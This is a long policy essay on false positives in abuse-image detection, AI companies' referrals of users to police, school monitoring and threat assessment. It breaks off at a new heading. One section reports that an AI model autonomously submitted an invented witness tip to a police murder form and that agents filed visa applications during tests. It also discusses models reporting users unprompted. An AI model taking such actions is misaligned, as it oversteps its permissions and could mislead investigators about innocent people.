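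Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right, an improvement that OpenAI could not have achieved by moving the old tool's threshold. But like the ratio published for Britain's benefit advances model, this comparison doesn't show how many flags are wrong.

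Early users of the classifier reported results that are hard to compare. At fal, which hosts AI image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material. Some of the other 28% may have been abuse material that was already known. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one flagged case in four led to a ban. This figure measures decisions about users rather than findings about images, and it may include lower-confidence flags. The base rate of abuse images may also differ between the two services.

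The classifier also misses abuse images of some children much more often than of others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that it caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. According to ROOST, it also performs worse for the youngest children, who are the least able to tell anybody what is happening to them. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers publish no such figures, so their tools could be better or worse.

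OpenAI says that a classifier score cannot establish abuse and that experts have to review the image, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026). Organisations that want the classifier must be able to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC.

OpenAI now warns ChatGPT users who look for child sexual abuse material, removes the conversation and suspends their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. A novelist or worried parent who triggers the warning by mistake learns that something went wrong while the consequences are small. However, removing the conversation may leave them without the text they would need to dispute the flag.

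### Has anybody opened the file?

In the United States, police can generally open a reported file without a warrant if an employee of the company opened it before the company reported it. This is because the Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government but not by private companies. The employee's search doesn't allow police to open anything else.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), software at the email provider AOL matched one of four images attached to a message. AOL forwarded the message, and an NCMEC analyst opened it and all four attachments. A federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC was either part of the government or acting for it, and that opening the message was a search. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court ruled that an officer should have had a warrant before opening four images that Google had reported based only on hash matches. Google's staff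 had previously seen the pictures that Wilson's files matched, but nobody there had opened the files themselves. Other appeals courts have allowed police to open hash-matched files without a warrant, so whether police need one can depend on where in the country the case is heard.

If a warrant is needed, a judge considers the evidence before an officer sees the file, which gives the user some protection. The protection is modest for a hash match, because a match with a carefully checked list is strong evidence. It could be greater for a classifier's score, but only if the judge knows how often such scores are right.

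A company can avoid this delay by having an employee look at the image before reporting it. The employee can also throw out obvious mistakes, such as a picture of a puppy. But somebody then has to spend their working day looking at images of child abuse. A company might reasonably check only a sample of hash matches for errors, but a person needs to check every image a classifier flags because nobody has judged that image before.

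### A photo for the doctor

A human check does not always prevent a mistaken report. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported on a San Francisco father it called Mark. His young son had a swollen penis, and a nurse asked for photos before a video appointment. Mark's phone copied the photos to his Google account, where a classifier flagged them. Google, whose process includes a human review, reported him and closed the account.

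The police obtained warrants for Mark's data and concluded that no crime had occurred. He learned of the investigation only after it ended, when the police wrote to him. The detective had tried to reach him earlier, but his phone number and email address were both with Google and no longer worked. Mark then appealed to Google with the police report as evidence, but Google still refused to restore the account, which had held years of family photos and contacts.

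A hash match could not have caused this mistake, because the photos were new. A reviewer who saw only the photos could not easily have corrected it, because the reason he took them was in the message from the doctor's office.

Asking Mark for an explanation at the start would have been risky, though, because a parent who really is abusing a child can destroy evidence or frighten the child into silence before the police arrive. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than most of those in earlier sections, because the victim may live with the suspect. But it no longer applied once the police had closed the case. By then Google had the result of a police investigation into one of its own flags, which companies rarely get, and it kept to its original decision.

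There was a medical explanation in this case that Google could have checked. It is true in general that the company's rules need not follow criminal law, and that a police decision not to charge someone doesn't prove innocence, but these points are a poor defence for not checking.

### What "not criminal" means

Police in Germany, Ireland and Switzerland have all said that many of the reports they receive through NCMEC do not concern a crime. The three countries count different things, although critics of scanning often treat their figures as error rates for the software. Germany's federal police count reports that are relevant under German criminal law. Ireland's police have separately counted the referrals that turned out not to show abuse. Switzerland's federal police sort the reports and pass some on to the cantons, so a report they don't pass on may simply contain too little information.

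American law treats a sexual image of anyone under 18 as abuse material, while some European countries allow two teenagers to exchange such pictures by consent. The EU's law on scanning, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), expressly lets countries set their own policies on consensual sexual activity involving young people. A detector can therefore correctly recognise a sexual picture of a 16-year-old and still produce a report that the local police must drop.

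Suppose, with invented figures, that a police force receives 1,000 reports and finds no crime in 500 of them. Of these, 200 show pictures that teenagers legally sent each other, 150 contain cartoons that are legal in that country, 100 are too incomplete to assess and 50 show innocent family scenes. The software misjudged only the family scenes, which make up 5% of all reports, so better software would do little to reduce the 500. The company could avoid reporting many of these users by taking local law into account first.

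This distinction matters much less to the people reported. A 16-year-old suffers an intrusion when a police officer examines their private pictures, whether the cause was a faulty classifier or a foreign legal definition. The false positives in the cost formula should therefore include both kinds of case, though the remedies differ.

### Reports the police can't use

A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study of the CyberTipline found that NCMEC was already having trouble following up on reports and needed better technology, according to *Tip line that guards against child sexual abuse images may struggle*, an article from *The Verge* reposted on techyes.pages.dev.

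According to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug, the number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now bundle reports about the same viral material. The drop doesn't mean there is less abuse. Reports rose slightly last year, to 21.3 million.

NCMEC classes a report as a "referral" if the company has supplied enough for the police to act on, which usually includes details of the user, the images and a possible location. It classes a report as "informational" if too much is missing, or if the image is a viral one that many people have already reported. For 2025, NCMEC gives totals of 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports received, so neither total can safely be turned into a share of them.

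More than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to tell where the offence took place. NCMEC lists twelve companies for which this was true of more than half of their reports, including Zoom, Grindr, the AI companies Character Technologies and X.AI, and Amazon's AI division. The Amazon division sent more than 1.1 million reports of suspected abuse images in AI training data, with no usable information about an offender or a victim. These reports made up nearly three-quarters of the 1.5 million that NCMEC linked to generative AI. They may help to get images removed, but they do not help the police identify anyone. NCMEC saw significant improvement from Amazon, Grindr and X.AI in early 2026.

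ThreatCluster's *NCMEC reports surge in child exploitation linked to AI* describes a US Senate Judiciary Committee inquiry into eight companies, including Meta and Roblox, that sent about 17 million reports between them. Many of the reports lacked details that investigators need. Companies risk fines if they fail to report and are largely immune from lawsuits if they report in good faith, so they have little reason to hold back a doubtful or incomplete report.

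Weak reports can harm children as well as suspects. A police unit that can open 100 reports a week might receive 100, including 10 that concern a child in danger, and find all 10. If companies then lower their thresholds, the unit might receive 400 reports a week, including 12 such cases. If it opened 100 at random, it would find about three. Good triage would prevent most of this loss, but it depends on the details that incomplete reports leave out.

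NCMEC does some of this sorting before the police see anything. Its software recognises files that staff have already labelled, which leaves them much more time for new ones, since fewer than half of the images and under a third of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports, about one in every 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

### Children the system would miss

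Those 53,000 reports are the best argument for a low threshold. A missed report can let someone keep abusing a child for years, and many victims are too young or frightened to seek help. Only about 5,700 of the reports from 2025 came directly from a victim. More than 800 reports concerned an offender who had travelled to meet a child. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after criminals obtained sexual pictures of them and demanded money.

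Some reports lead investigators to child victims. Since 2023, NCMEC has counted more than 275 identified victims in abuse material made with AI, including real children whose pictures offenders had altered. These victims are a small part of the problem, because most abuse material does not involve AI.

EU privacy rules that took effect in December 2020 cast doubt on the legality of companies' voluntary scanning until a temporary exemption allowed it the next year. Reports about EU countries fell by about 58% during that gap, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. A week earlier, Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, had expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

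A 58% fall in reports does not mean police found 58% fewer children, because many of the missing reports would have been duplicates, about old images, or impossible to act on. But nobody could have picked out the urgent ones in advance, so some children probably went without help. The number of children identified per thousand reports, broken down by detection method, would show the harm done by a gap in scanning much more clearly.

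As with bank alerts, the serious harm of missing a real case justifies a low threshold for having a trained person look at a file, but not for closing an account or searching a home.

### Europe's choice of detector

EU governments restored voluntary scanning in July 2026 with a law that lasts until 3 April 2028. Apps with end-to-end encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal, remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). This encryption prevents the company from reading messages.

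The law's preamble calls for complaint procedures, particularly for people whose innocent material a company has removed or reported, but these are of little use to someone who never learns about the report. Companies must also publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology, along with the number of complaints and how they ended. The first reports are due six months after the law takes effect. Their error figures could be the most useful in this field, if companies find out which reports were wrong. The preamble confirms that a company may ask the police to acknowledge receipt of a report, but an acknowledgement doesn't include the outcome.

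Permanent rules are still under negotiation. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) describes the positions in a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes. Some others would allow searches only for known images. The European Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, a judge would give that approval. Negotiators have provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

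Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the scanning plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The talks are due to end on 8 December, but Reuter (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, that the two sides had not settled important points.

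The Parliament's plan would greatly reduce false positives. Searching only for known images rules out mistakes like the one about Mark's photos, and searching only people under suspicion raises the base rate. But the plan would miss abusers whom nobody suspects, and new images even on a suspect's account. The full range of searches that some governments want would find more of these cases, but it would also have software classify the private pictures and conversations of a great many innocent people. If those governments get their way, requiring a trained person to check every classifier flag before the company sends a report would remove some mistakes. Mark's case shows that it would not remove all of them, so users would also need a way to explain a picture once the police no longer need secrecy.

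## When do AI companies report their users to the police?

US federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, but gives them much more discretion when a user talks about shooting someone. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids online services to disclose the contents of people's messages. An exception, 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8), lets a service give them to a government body if it believes in good faith that somebody could die or be seriously hurt and that the emergency is too urgent to wait.

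The exception permits a report but doesn't require one, and very little evidence is enough. To act in good faith, the company must honestly believe there is an emergency, but it doesn't have to be right, and the Act doesn't specify how probable the danger has to be. No judge checks the evidence first, as one would before issuing a warrant, and the exception doesn't require anyone to tell the user. When Congress passed the Act in 1986, it had in mind services that carry and store messages between people, so lawyers can argue about how it applies to a conversation with a company's own software. Either way, companies mostly set their own thresholds for referring users to the police.

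### The companies' written standards

OpenAI refers a user to the police when its staff find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Anthropic's published wording is broader and does not require the harm to be imminent. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect in July 2026. The policy lets Anthropic share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Anthropic may also share data to deal with illegal activity, enforce its terms, or protect its own rights, property and safety.

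The two texts can't be compared directly, because OpenAI describes when it does report people and Anthropic describes when it may. Anthropic's reviewers could well apply a stricter rule than the policy requires. Their process seems to resemble OpenAI's. According to a Florida arrest report described in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, severe cases go to a human review team, and that team contacts the police.

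*Anthropic's new privacy policy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the July wording under the heading "good faith replaces a warrant". That overstates the change, since the previous policy already let Anthropic disclose data if it decided this was necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. The essay also points to Anthropic's policy on government requests, in which the company makes a stricter promise to release user data only in response to valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless it believes an emergency may result in imminent physical harm or death. The essay warns that, under pressure, the weaker binding text tends to override a promise like this. A simpler problem is that the promise covers only government requests for data, so it does not restrain an employee who decides to call the police.

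The essay accepts that such clauses are standard in the industry. Google's privacy policy has long had a similar good-faith clause about harm to Google, its users or the public, and Meta's rules on violent content have for years provided for working with the police when the company sees a genuine risk of physical harm. None of these clauses specifies how likely harm must be, so two companies with the same wording could report very different numbers of people.

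### Bans, notice and appeals

A banned user normally finds out, because the account stops working. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user, and that this shows users they have crossed a line. It reviews appeals against bans but mentions no way to appeal a referral to the police.

Anthropic also lets banned users appeal. In the first half of 2025, it received about 35,000 appeals and restored about 1,000 accounts as a result, roughly 3%. These figures cover bans of every kind. Anthropic judged the appeals against its own bans, so the figures don't show that the other 97% were correct.

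Anthropic promises, with exceptions, to notify users when a government requests their data. Like the promise about warrants, this covers only requests, so users whom Anthropic reports to the police on its own initiative have no assurance of being told.

Secrecy about a referral is also harder to defend when the company bans the user at the same time. A bank that reports a suspicious payment can leave the account open so that the customer notices nothing. Someone who describes an attack and then loses their account for violence has good reason to suspect that a person read the conversation. If warning the suspect would be dangerous, the company should delay the ban until the police have decided what to do. A company that doesn't consider the danger serious enough to delay the ban needs another reason for never mentioning the referral.

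OpenAI has added some steps milder than reporting users to the police. In *ChatGPT teen safety*, Constantin (2026) reports that since July the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which a user fixates on seriously harming another person, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. In April OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, who is notified when the user may need support.

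A parent can often tell whether a child was doing homework or planning an attack, and can ask about it the same evening without anyone opening a police file, though this doesn't help if the parent is the intended victim. Steps like alerting parents also affect the threshold for calling the police, because the harm of not calling is the extra harm compared with whatever the company does instead. Suppose a false referral does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 100. If the company would otherwise do nothing, the threshold is a 1 ÷ 101 probability of an attack, or about 1%. If alerting the parents would prevent half of the attacks that a referral would prevent, the extra harm from not calling the police is 50 units, and the threshold rises to about 2%.

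### Tumbler Ridge

In OpenAI's best-known failure to report a user to the police, its software flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 after the user described scenarios involving gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

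In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. After the police released the name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. OpenAI gave that account to the police.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting, and O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to the country's AI minister two days later. O'Leary explains that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", so it did not refer the account to the police. OpenAI had since adopted the "more flexible" criteria it uses now, which do not require a stated target, means and time. O'Leary writes that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would make a referral under these criteria.

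The leaders arguably applied their standard correctly, since the attack came about eight months after the ban, which is not imminent in any ordinary sense. The employees who wanted to call the police were right about the danger, but a rule limited to imminent danger could exclude a person like this even when reviewers apply it well. OpenAI's current standard still contains the word "imminent". If the company would now refer the same account to the police on the same evidence, its reviewers must be interpreting "imminent" much more loosely than its leaders did in 2025, and outsiders can't tell how loosely.

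O'Leary dates work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter of 26 February, so OpenAI had apparently started to loosen its standard before the attack. The account was closed by then, and the letter doesn't describe anyone reviewing old bans. A company that lowers its threshold should recheck the cases it recently dismissed under the old one, because its software won't flag a closed account again. This would take little work compared with scanning everyone's new messages, though some of the old evidence would be out of date.

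OpenAI's assurance that it would now refer the account is weak evidence that the new criteria are better, because everyone applying them knows what the user went on to do. The company could test them by giving reviewers all the accounts it banned for violence in June 2025, without saying which one belonged to the attacker. Suppose there were 500 such accounts and reviewers picked out 100, including the attacker's. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would then have referred the attacker to the police along with up to 99 other people, and it could compare that number with how many it referred under the old criteria. If the 100 did not include the attacker's account, the new criteria would have made no difference in the case that prompted so much criticism.

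Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited the user and found grounds to act, or they might have opened a case and closed it without acting. But a ban by itself could do very little to protect people in the town, because it stopped OpenAI from seeing what the user wrote on that account, and the user opened another account.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds that OpenAI's software uses to detect possible violence. Those reviews could reduce misses at the first stage, but they would not have changed the outcome here, because the software had flagged the user and the miss happened in human review.

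### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026, very few relative to its users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to O'Leary. If it has 500 million users, it reported about one in 2.5 million that quarter. But OpenAI volunteered information much more often than governments asked for it in emergencies. It counts 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, so its monthly rate of referrals in the third quarter was about 14 times the earlier monthly rate of requests. The periods differ, and referrals may have risen during the year.

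Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Even if OpenAI reported an increase, it would be hard to interpret, because it could result from looser criteria, more users, better software or more people planning violence.

OpenAI says the referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and cites two news reports, one on the Brazilian farmer and one on a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. OpenAI chose these two cases, which are about 1% of the total, and it is unclear whether there was a plot to disrupt in the farmer's case.

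The number is so small that an auditor could check every file. If each file took five hours to check against the police outcome, 200 files would take 1,000 hours, which two or three people could manage in a quarter. The obstacle is getting the outcomes from police forces in many countries.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo reports that it will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but that OpenAI has not committed to particular figures. Even if OpenAI is frank, the first report could give only provisional outcomes, because many referrals from November and December will probably be unresolved when it appears. The Brazilian inquiry, for example, was still open almost three months after the arrest. The most informative approach would be to follow the same referrals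 through later reports until each ends in a charge, a finding that it was unfounded, or a decision not to investigate.

Examples chosen by the company can't replace this. A useful set of examples would include successes, a referral that turned out to be wrong, and a dismissed flag that should have been referred.

### Two reports by Anthropic

In late September 2026, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, according to the arrest report that Constantin describes. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's review team reported her, and deputies detained her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary". Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under a state law against written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism. A court appointed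 a public defender and set her arraignment, where she would answer the charge, for 2 November.

Anthropic had stronger evidence than a single outburst, because the second message suggested that she had the means. But she may not have expected any person to read either message, and the court may have to decide whether something typed to a chatbot counts as a threat.

The charge concerns the words themselves, so prosecutors do not have to prove that she had begun an attack. Brazilian law normally requires prosecutors to prove more, so the same message can lead to a felony charge in one country and no charge in another. If a company applies one standard worldwide, the harm from its false positives will vary greatly with where the user lives.

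The second case came from South Korea. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, describes a man in his 40s who grew frustrated with Claude's answers in November and threatened to "blow up" Anthropic's headquarters in California. Police in the city of Namyangju think he was joking. According to local media, Anthropic sent his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. On 2 December officers searched his home for explosives, with a tactical unit on standby. They found nothing dangerous and closed the case.

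The police corrected the mistake quickly but, as with Taki Allen's bag of crisps, only a check beforehand could have prevented the harm. Some of the relevant evidence was available from the start. The man was on the other side of the Pacific from the building he threatened, which made an immediate attack unlikely, and he had been arguing with the software just before. If the police received only the threat and not the exchange that provoked it, they lacked the best evidence that he didn't mean it. (How far anyone can judge intent from text is a harder question.)

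Each organisation in the chain could defend passing the case on. Neither Anthropic nor the FBI could search the man's home, so the local police were the first who could check for explosives. They could have phoned him or sent two officers to talk to him, but that would have warned him if he had been making a bomb. A doubtful case was easiest to stop at the beginning, where somebody could read the whole conversation.

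These two cases and the OpenAI referrals described earlier are not a representative sample of what happens after a report, because cases reach the news when the police make an arrest, search a home or go to court. Referrals that an officer reads and puts aside do not become public.

### When the company is the target

In the South Korean case, Anthropic was both the alleged target and the company that screened the messages and decided to report them. A business that receives a bomb threat is entitled to call the police, even if the threat arrives through its own product, and its employees deserve the same protection as anyone else.

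But the company has a stronger incentive to report threats against itself. In the earlier invented example, the company lost 0.1 units from a false referral and 100 from a miss, so the threshold that suited it was 0.1%. If it loses 100 units from missing an attack on its own staff but only 20 from missing an attack on a stranger, its threshold for threats against strangers is about 0.5%. It would report threats against its staff at about a fifth of the probability it required for threats against strangers, even if the danger to life were the same.

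Anthropic's privacy policy does not correct this, since it expressly covers disclosures that protect the company's own property and safety. Where Section 2702(b)(8) applies, it is narrower than the policy because it covers danger to people but not to property.

Threats against Anthropic also probably include an unusually large share of empty ones, because people who are angry with a chatbot are likely to direct their anger at the company that made it. The company can also protect itself in ways it can't protect a stranger. It can post a guard or warn the reception desk while it finds out more, which reduces the harm from not calling the police at once. Both points suggest the threshold for reporting a threat should be somewhat higher when the target is the company than when it is somebody else, although the company has an incentive to set it lower.

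One case can't show that Anthropic treats threats against itself differently. The company could help readers judge by publishing how many of its referrals concerned such threats, and how many referrals of each kind proved unfounded. An outside reviewer could also decide on referrals about threats against the company, if one were available within about an hour. In a real emergency, the company would still have to act alone and have its decision checked afterwards.

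The authority can have a conflict of interest too. In Florida, the sheriff's office that the woman allegedly threatened sent the deputies who arrested her, and one of its detectives took over the investigation. A court still has to decide whether she is guilty, but a sheriff's office may struggle to judge neutrally whether a threat against its own deputies was serious.

### A false tip from Claude

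In all of these cases a person decided to contact the police, but in July 2026 an AI model did so by itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company did not name the organisations involved, but the Philadelphia police identified themselves as one of them.

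ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, the model filled in the tip form. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) adds that the model asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left no name or contact details.

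The instructions had barred Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

The tip did no known damage. The police say their system marked it as spam and never forwarded it to homicide detectives, though they did not explain why. If it had reached them, it could have been more misleading than a false flag, because a flag refers to something the person wrote, which an officer can read. This tip was an invented witness statement. If detectives already suspected an innocent man who fitted the description, it would have seemed to place him near the scene, and he would have had no way of knowing that the witness did not exist.

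Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Such delays matter because a tip is hard to withdraw once investigators have acted on it. Anthropic also briefed the White House, and officials then said that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents. Stan reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal tests. This should prevent a repeat in those tests, but not in ordinary use by customers whose agents fill in forms.

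The wider risk is that AI agents could flood tip lines with baseless reports. The effort of writing to the police deters some baseless tips from people, but an agent can send a thousand plausible ones with little effort. Police could respond with stricter spam filters, but these would also discard some real tips from frightened people who leave no name. An authority that records anonymous tips without checking them, as the Dutch tax authority did in its FSV database, would be especially vulnerable to false tips.

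Some people worry more about models that report users on purpose. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a comment on Anthropic's disclosures about Claude's behaviour, warns of false positives "going through the roof" and expects them to harm curious or unconventional people whose questions look illegal to a model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the model should behave, says that for now Claude should basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, partly because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough.

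That rule would not have prevented the Philadelphia tip, because Claude was completing an example task it had made up, not trying to expose anyone. Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Stan, though officials processed none of them. According to the privacy policy reproduced by ConductAtlas, Claude's outputs may lead to actions outside Anthropic's services, such as sending communications, depending on the permissions users grant. Preventing false tips therefore also requires limiting what an agent can do, for instance by making it ask a person before it submits anything to a police or immigration website.

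## Can reviewers tell a real danger from a joke, a story or a mistake?

Operators usually answer criticism of their thresholds by saying that a person checks each flag before anything serious happens. OpenAI and Anthropic describe human review before a referral, and immigration authorities say that an official always makes the final decision. These assurances are reassuring only if the reviewer can judge danger from the material available and would notice when the software was wrong.

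### How professionals assess a threat

Threat assessment is the professional method for judging whether a particular person may carry out an attack. It grew out of US Secret Service work after attacks on public figures. Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021), in *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, explain that it examines what someone does and says, not what kind of person they are. Assessors ask whether the person has chosen a target, can get a weapon, has a time in mind and has begun to prepare, for instance by visiting the place. They also check for leakage, where the person tells a third party about an intention to do harm.

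Much of this evidence isn't in what the person typed. A school's assessment team can talk to a student, ask the parents whether there is a gun at home and find out what provoked the remark. A chatbot company's reviewer can read a user's claim to own a gun but can't check it.

Outsiders don't know how closely company reviewers follow this method. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) read 27 public documents from six American AI companies for *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* and found none that disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. They argue that companies should normally require an identifiable target for a referral, with narrow exceptions published in advance. Such a rule would spare many people who are merely angry, but it could miss attackers. Of the 79 mass shooters who leaked their plans in Peterson and colleagues' data, 44 had spoken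 only of violence in general.

### How often attackers give warning

Seventy-nine of the 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019 (46%) leaked their plans beforehand. Younger attackers leaked more often, including 12 of the 13 who attacked schools (not counting colleges). The real shares may be higher, because the researchers relied on public records. Of the 79, 52 leaked in person and only 10 online. The data end before chatbots became popular, so the share who type their plans is probably higher now.

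Some warnings also come too late. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 had posted online for weeks, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* identifies only his final post as leakage, and he wrote it about a minute before he went in.

Even if every attacker leaked, most people who say such things would not be attackers. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* points out that only a tiny fraction of the many people who show the warning signs attack, and that leakage can take the form of a joke. At the base rate of one in a million from the invented chatbot example, the chance that someone is planning an attack is only about one in 11,000 even if they make a remark that is 90 times as common among attackers as among other people.

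Red flags also far outnumber attackers in practice. Securly, which sells monitoring software to schools, examined almost 1.2 million conversations between students and AI tools over 12 weeks. It treated about one in 50 as a red flag for violence, cyberbullying or self-harm, according to Education Week (2026). That is roughly 24,000 red flags, compared with 13 school attackers in Peterson and colleagues' 54 years of data. The comparison exaggerates the gap because most of the dangers Securly looks for are much more common than mass shootings, but no reasonable correction would close it.

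### Suicide prediction as a test

Researchers can check predictions of suicide much better than predictions of attacks, because hospitals and death registers record what happened. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. Depending on the outcome and the type of study, the algorithms caught between 45% and 82% of real cases, and between 6% and 17% of their flags were correct. They did no better than the older risk questionnaires that many clinical guidelines advise against using.

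Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a typical algorithm would perform in different groups. The table assumes that a high-risk label is ten times as common among real cases as among other people.

| Group and outcome | Base rate over a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Patients discharged after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| Patients discharged after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

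They conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment, and that hospitals should assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves. A chatbot company can't interview all its users, but it can follow the same principle by offering a crisis line to anyone who seems in trouble, without first deciding who is dangerous.

Most of these algorithms worked from medical records, and a user who describes a plan for tomorrow provides stronger evidence than a past diagnosis does. A good reviewer might therefore do better than the algorithms did, but would be looking for something even rarer than suicide.

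### What gets past reviewers in schools

Schools offer some of the best evidence about flags that people have already reviewed, because staff can ask the student and often learn the truth the same day. About 1,500 American school districts use Gaggle, which scans what students write on school accounts. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that the software sends a screenshot of anything worrying to Gaggle's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it might be serious.

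In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. According to *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press analysis by Lurye (2025), school officials decided that almost two-thirds were not a problem, including over 200 that came from homework. If Gaggle followed its usual process there, these roughly 800 false alarms had already passed a human check. The figures don't include the flags that reviewers threw out, so review may still have helped a great deal.

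We should also expect precision to be much lower than just over a third for planned attacks. Gaggle looks for bullying, self-harm and suicide as well as violence, and many teenagers have at least one of these problems. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which is a serious benefit if they are right.

Students sometimes corrected the mistakes. Gaggle deleted photographs by members of a Lawrence photography class because it misclassified them as nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. Some students had kept copies, which showed that the alarm was false, and the district later adjusted the settings. Both corrections would have been unlikely if the flags had gone to an outside authority without the students' knowledge.

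Fiction can get students flagged too. Gaggle flagged about 10% of students in Vancouver, Washington, within a year, and about one in four at the district's arts school, perhaps because its students do more creative writing. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being careful, though she found it a bit much.

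The harm from such a flag depends on who acts on it. In Tennessee, friends teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she replied that on Thursday they would "kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged the message. Police arrested her that morning, and she spent the night in a cell. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated it as "a teachable moment". A reviewer can reasonably forward a doubtful message if they expect the school to talk privately with the student, but forwarding it is much harder to defend if the school will call the police.

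Not all school-monitoring companies have people review flags. Lightspeed Systems, which sells a competing product, cites peer-reviewed research in which 71% of these companies used AI to flag students but only 43% reported having human review teams.

It can also be hard for students to find out how the system works. Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that Gaggle often intercepted students' requests for help before they reached a teacher or counsellor, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. The district later switched monitoring services without announcing it, and student journalists waited months for records about the change. A federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of their legal fees for breaking the state's open-records law, according to Schneider's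 *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (2026). A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

### Language models as reviewers

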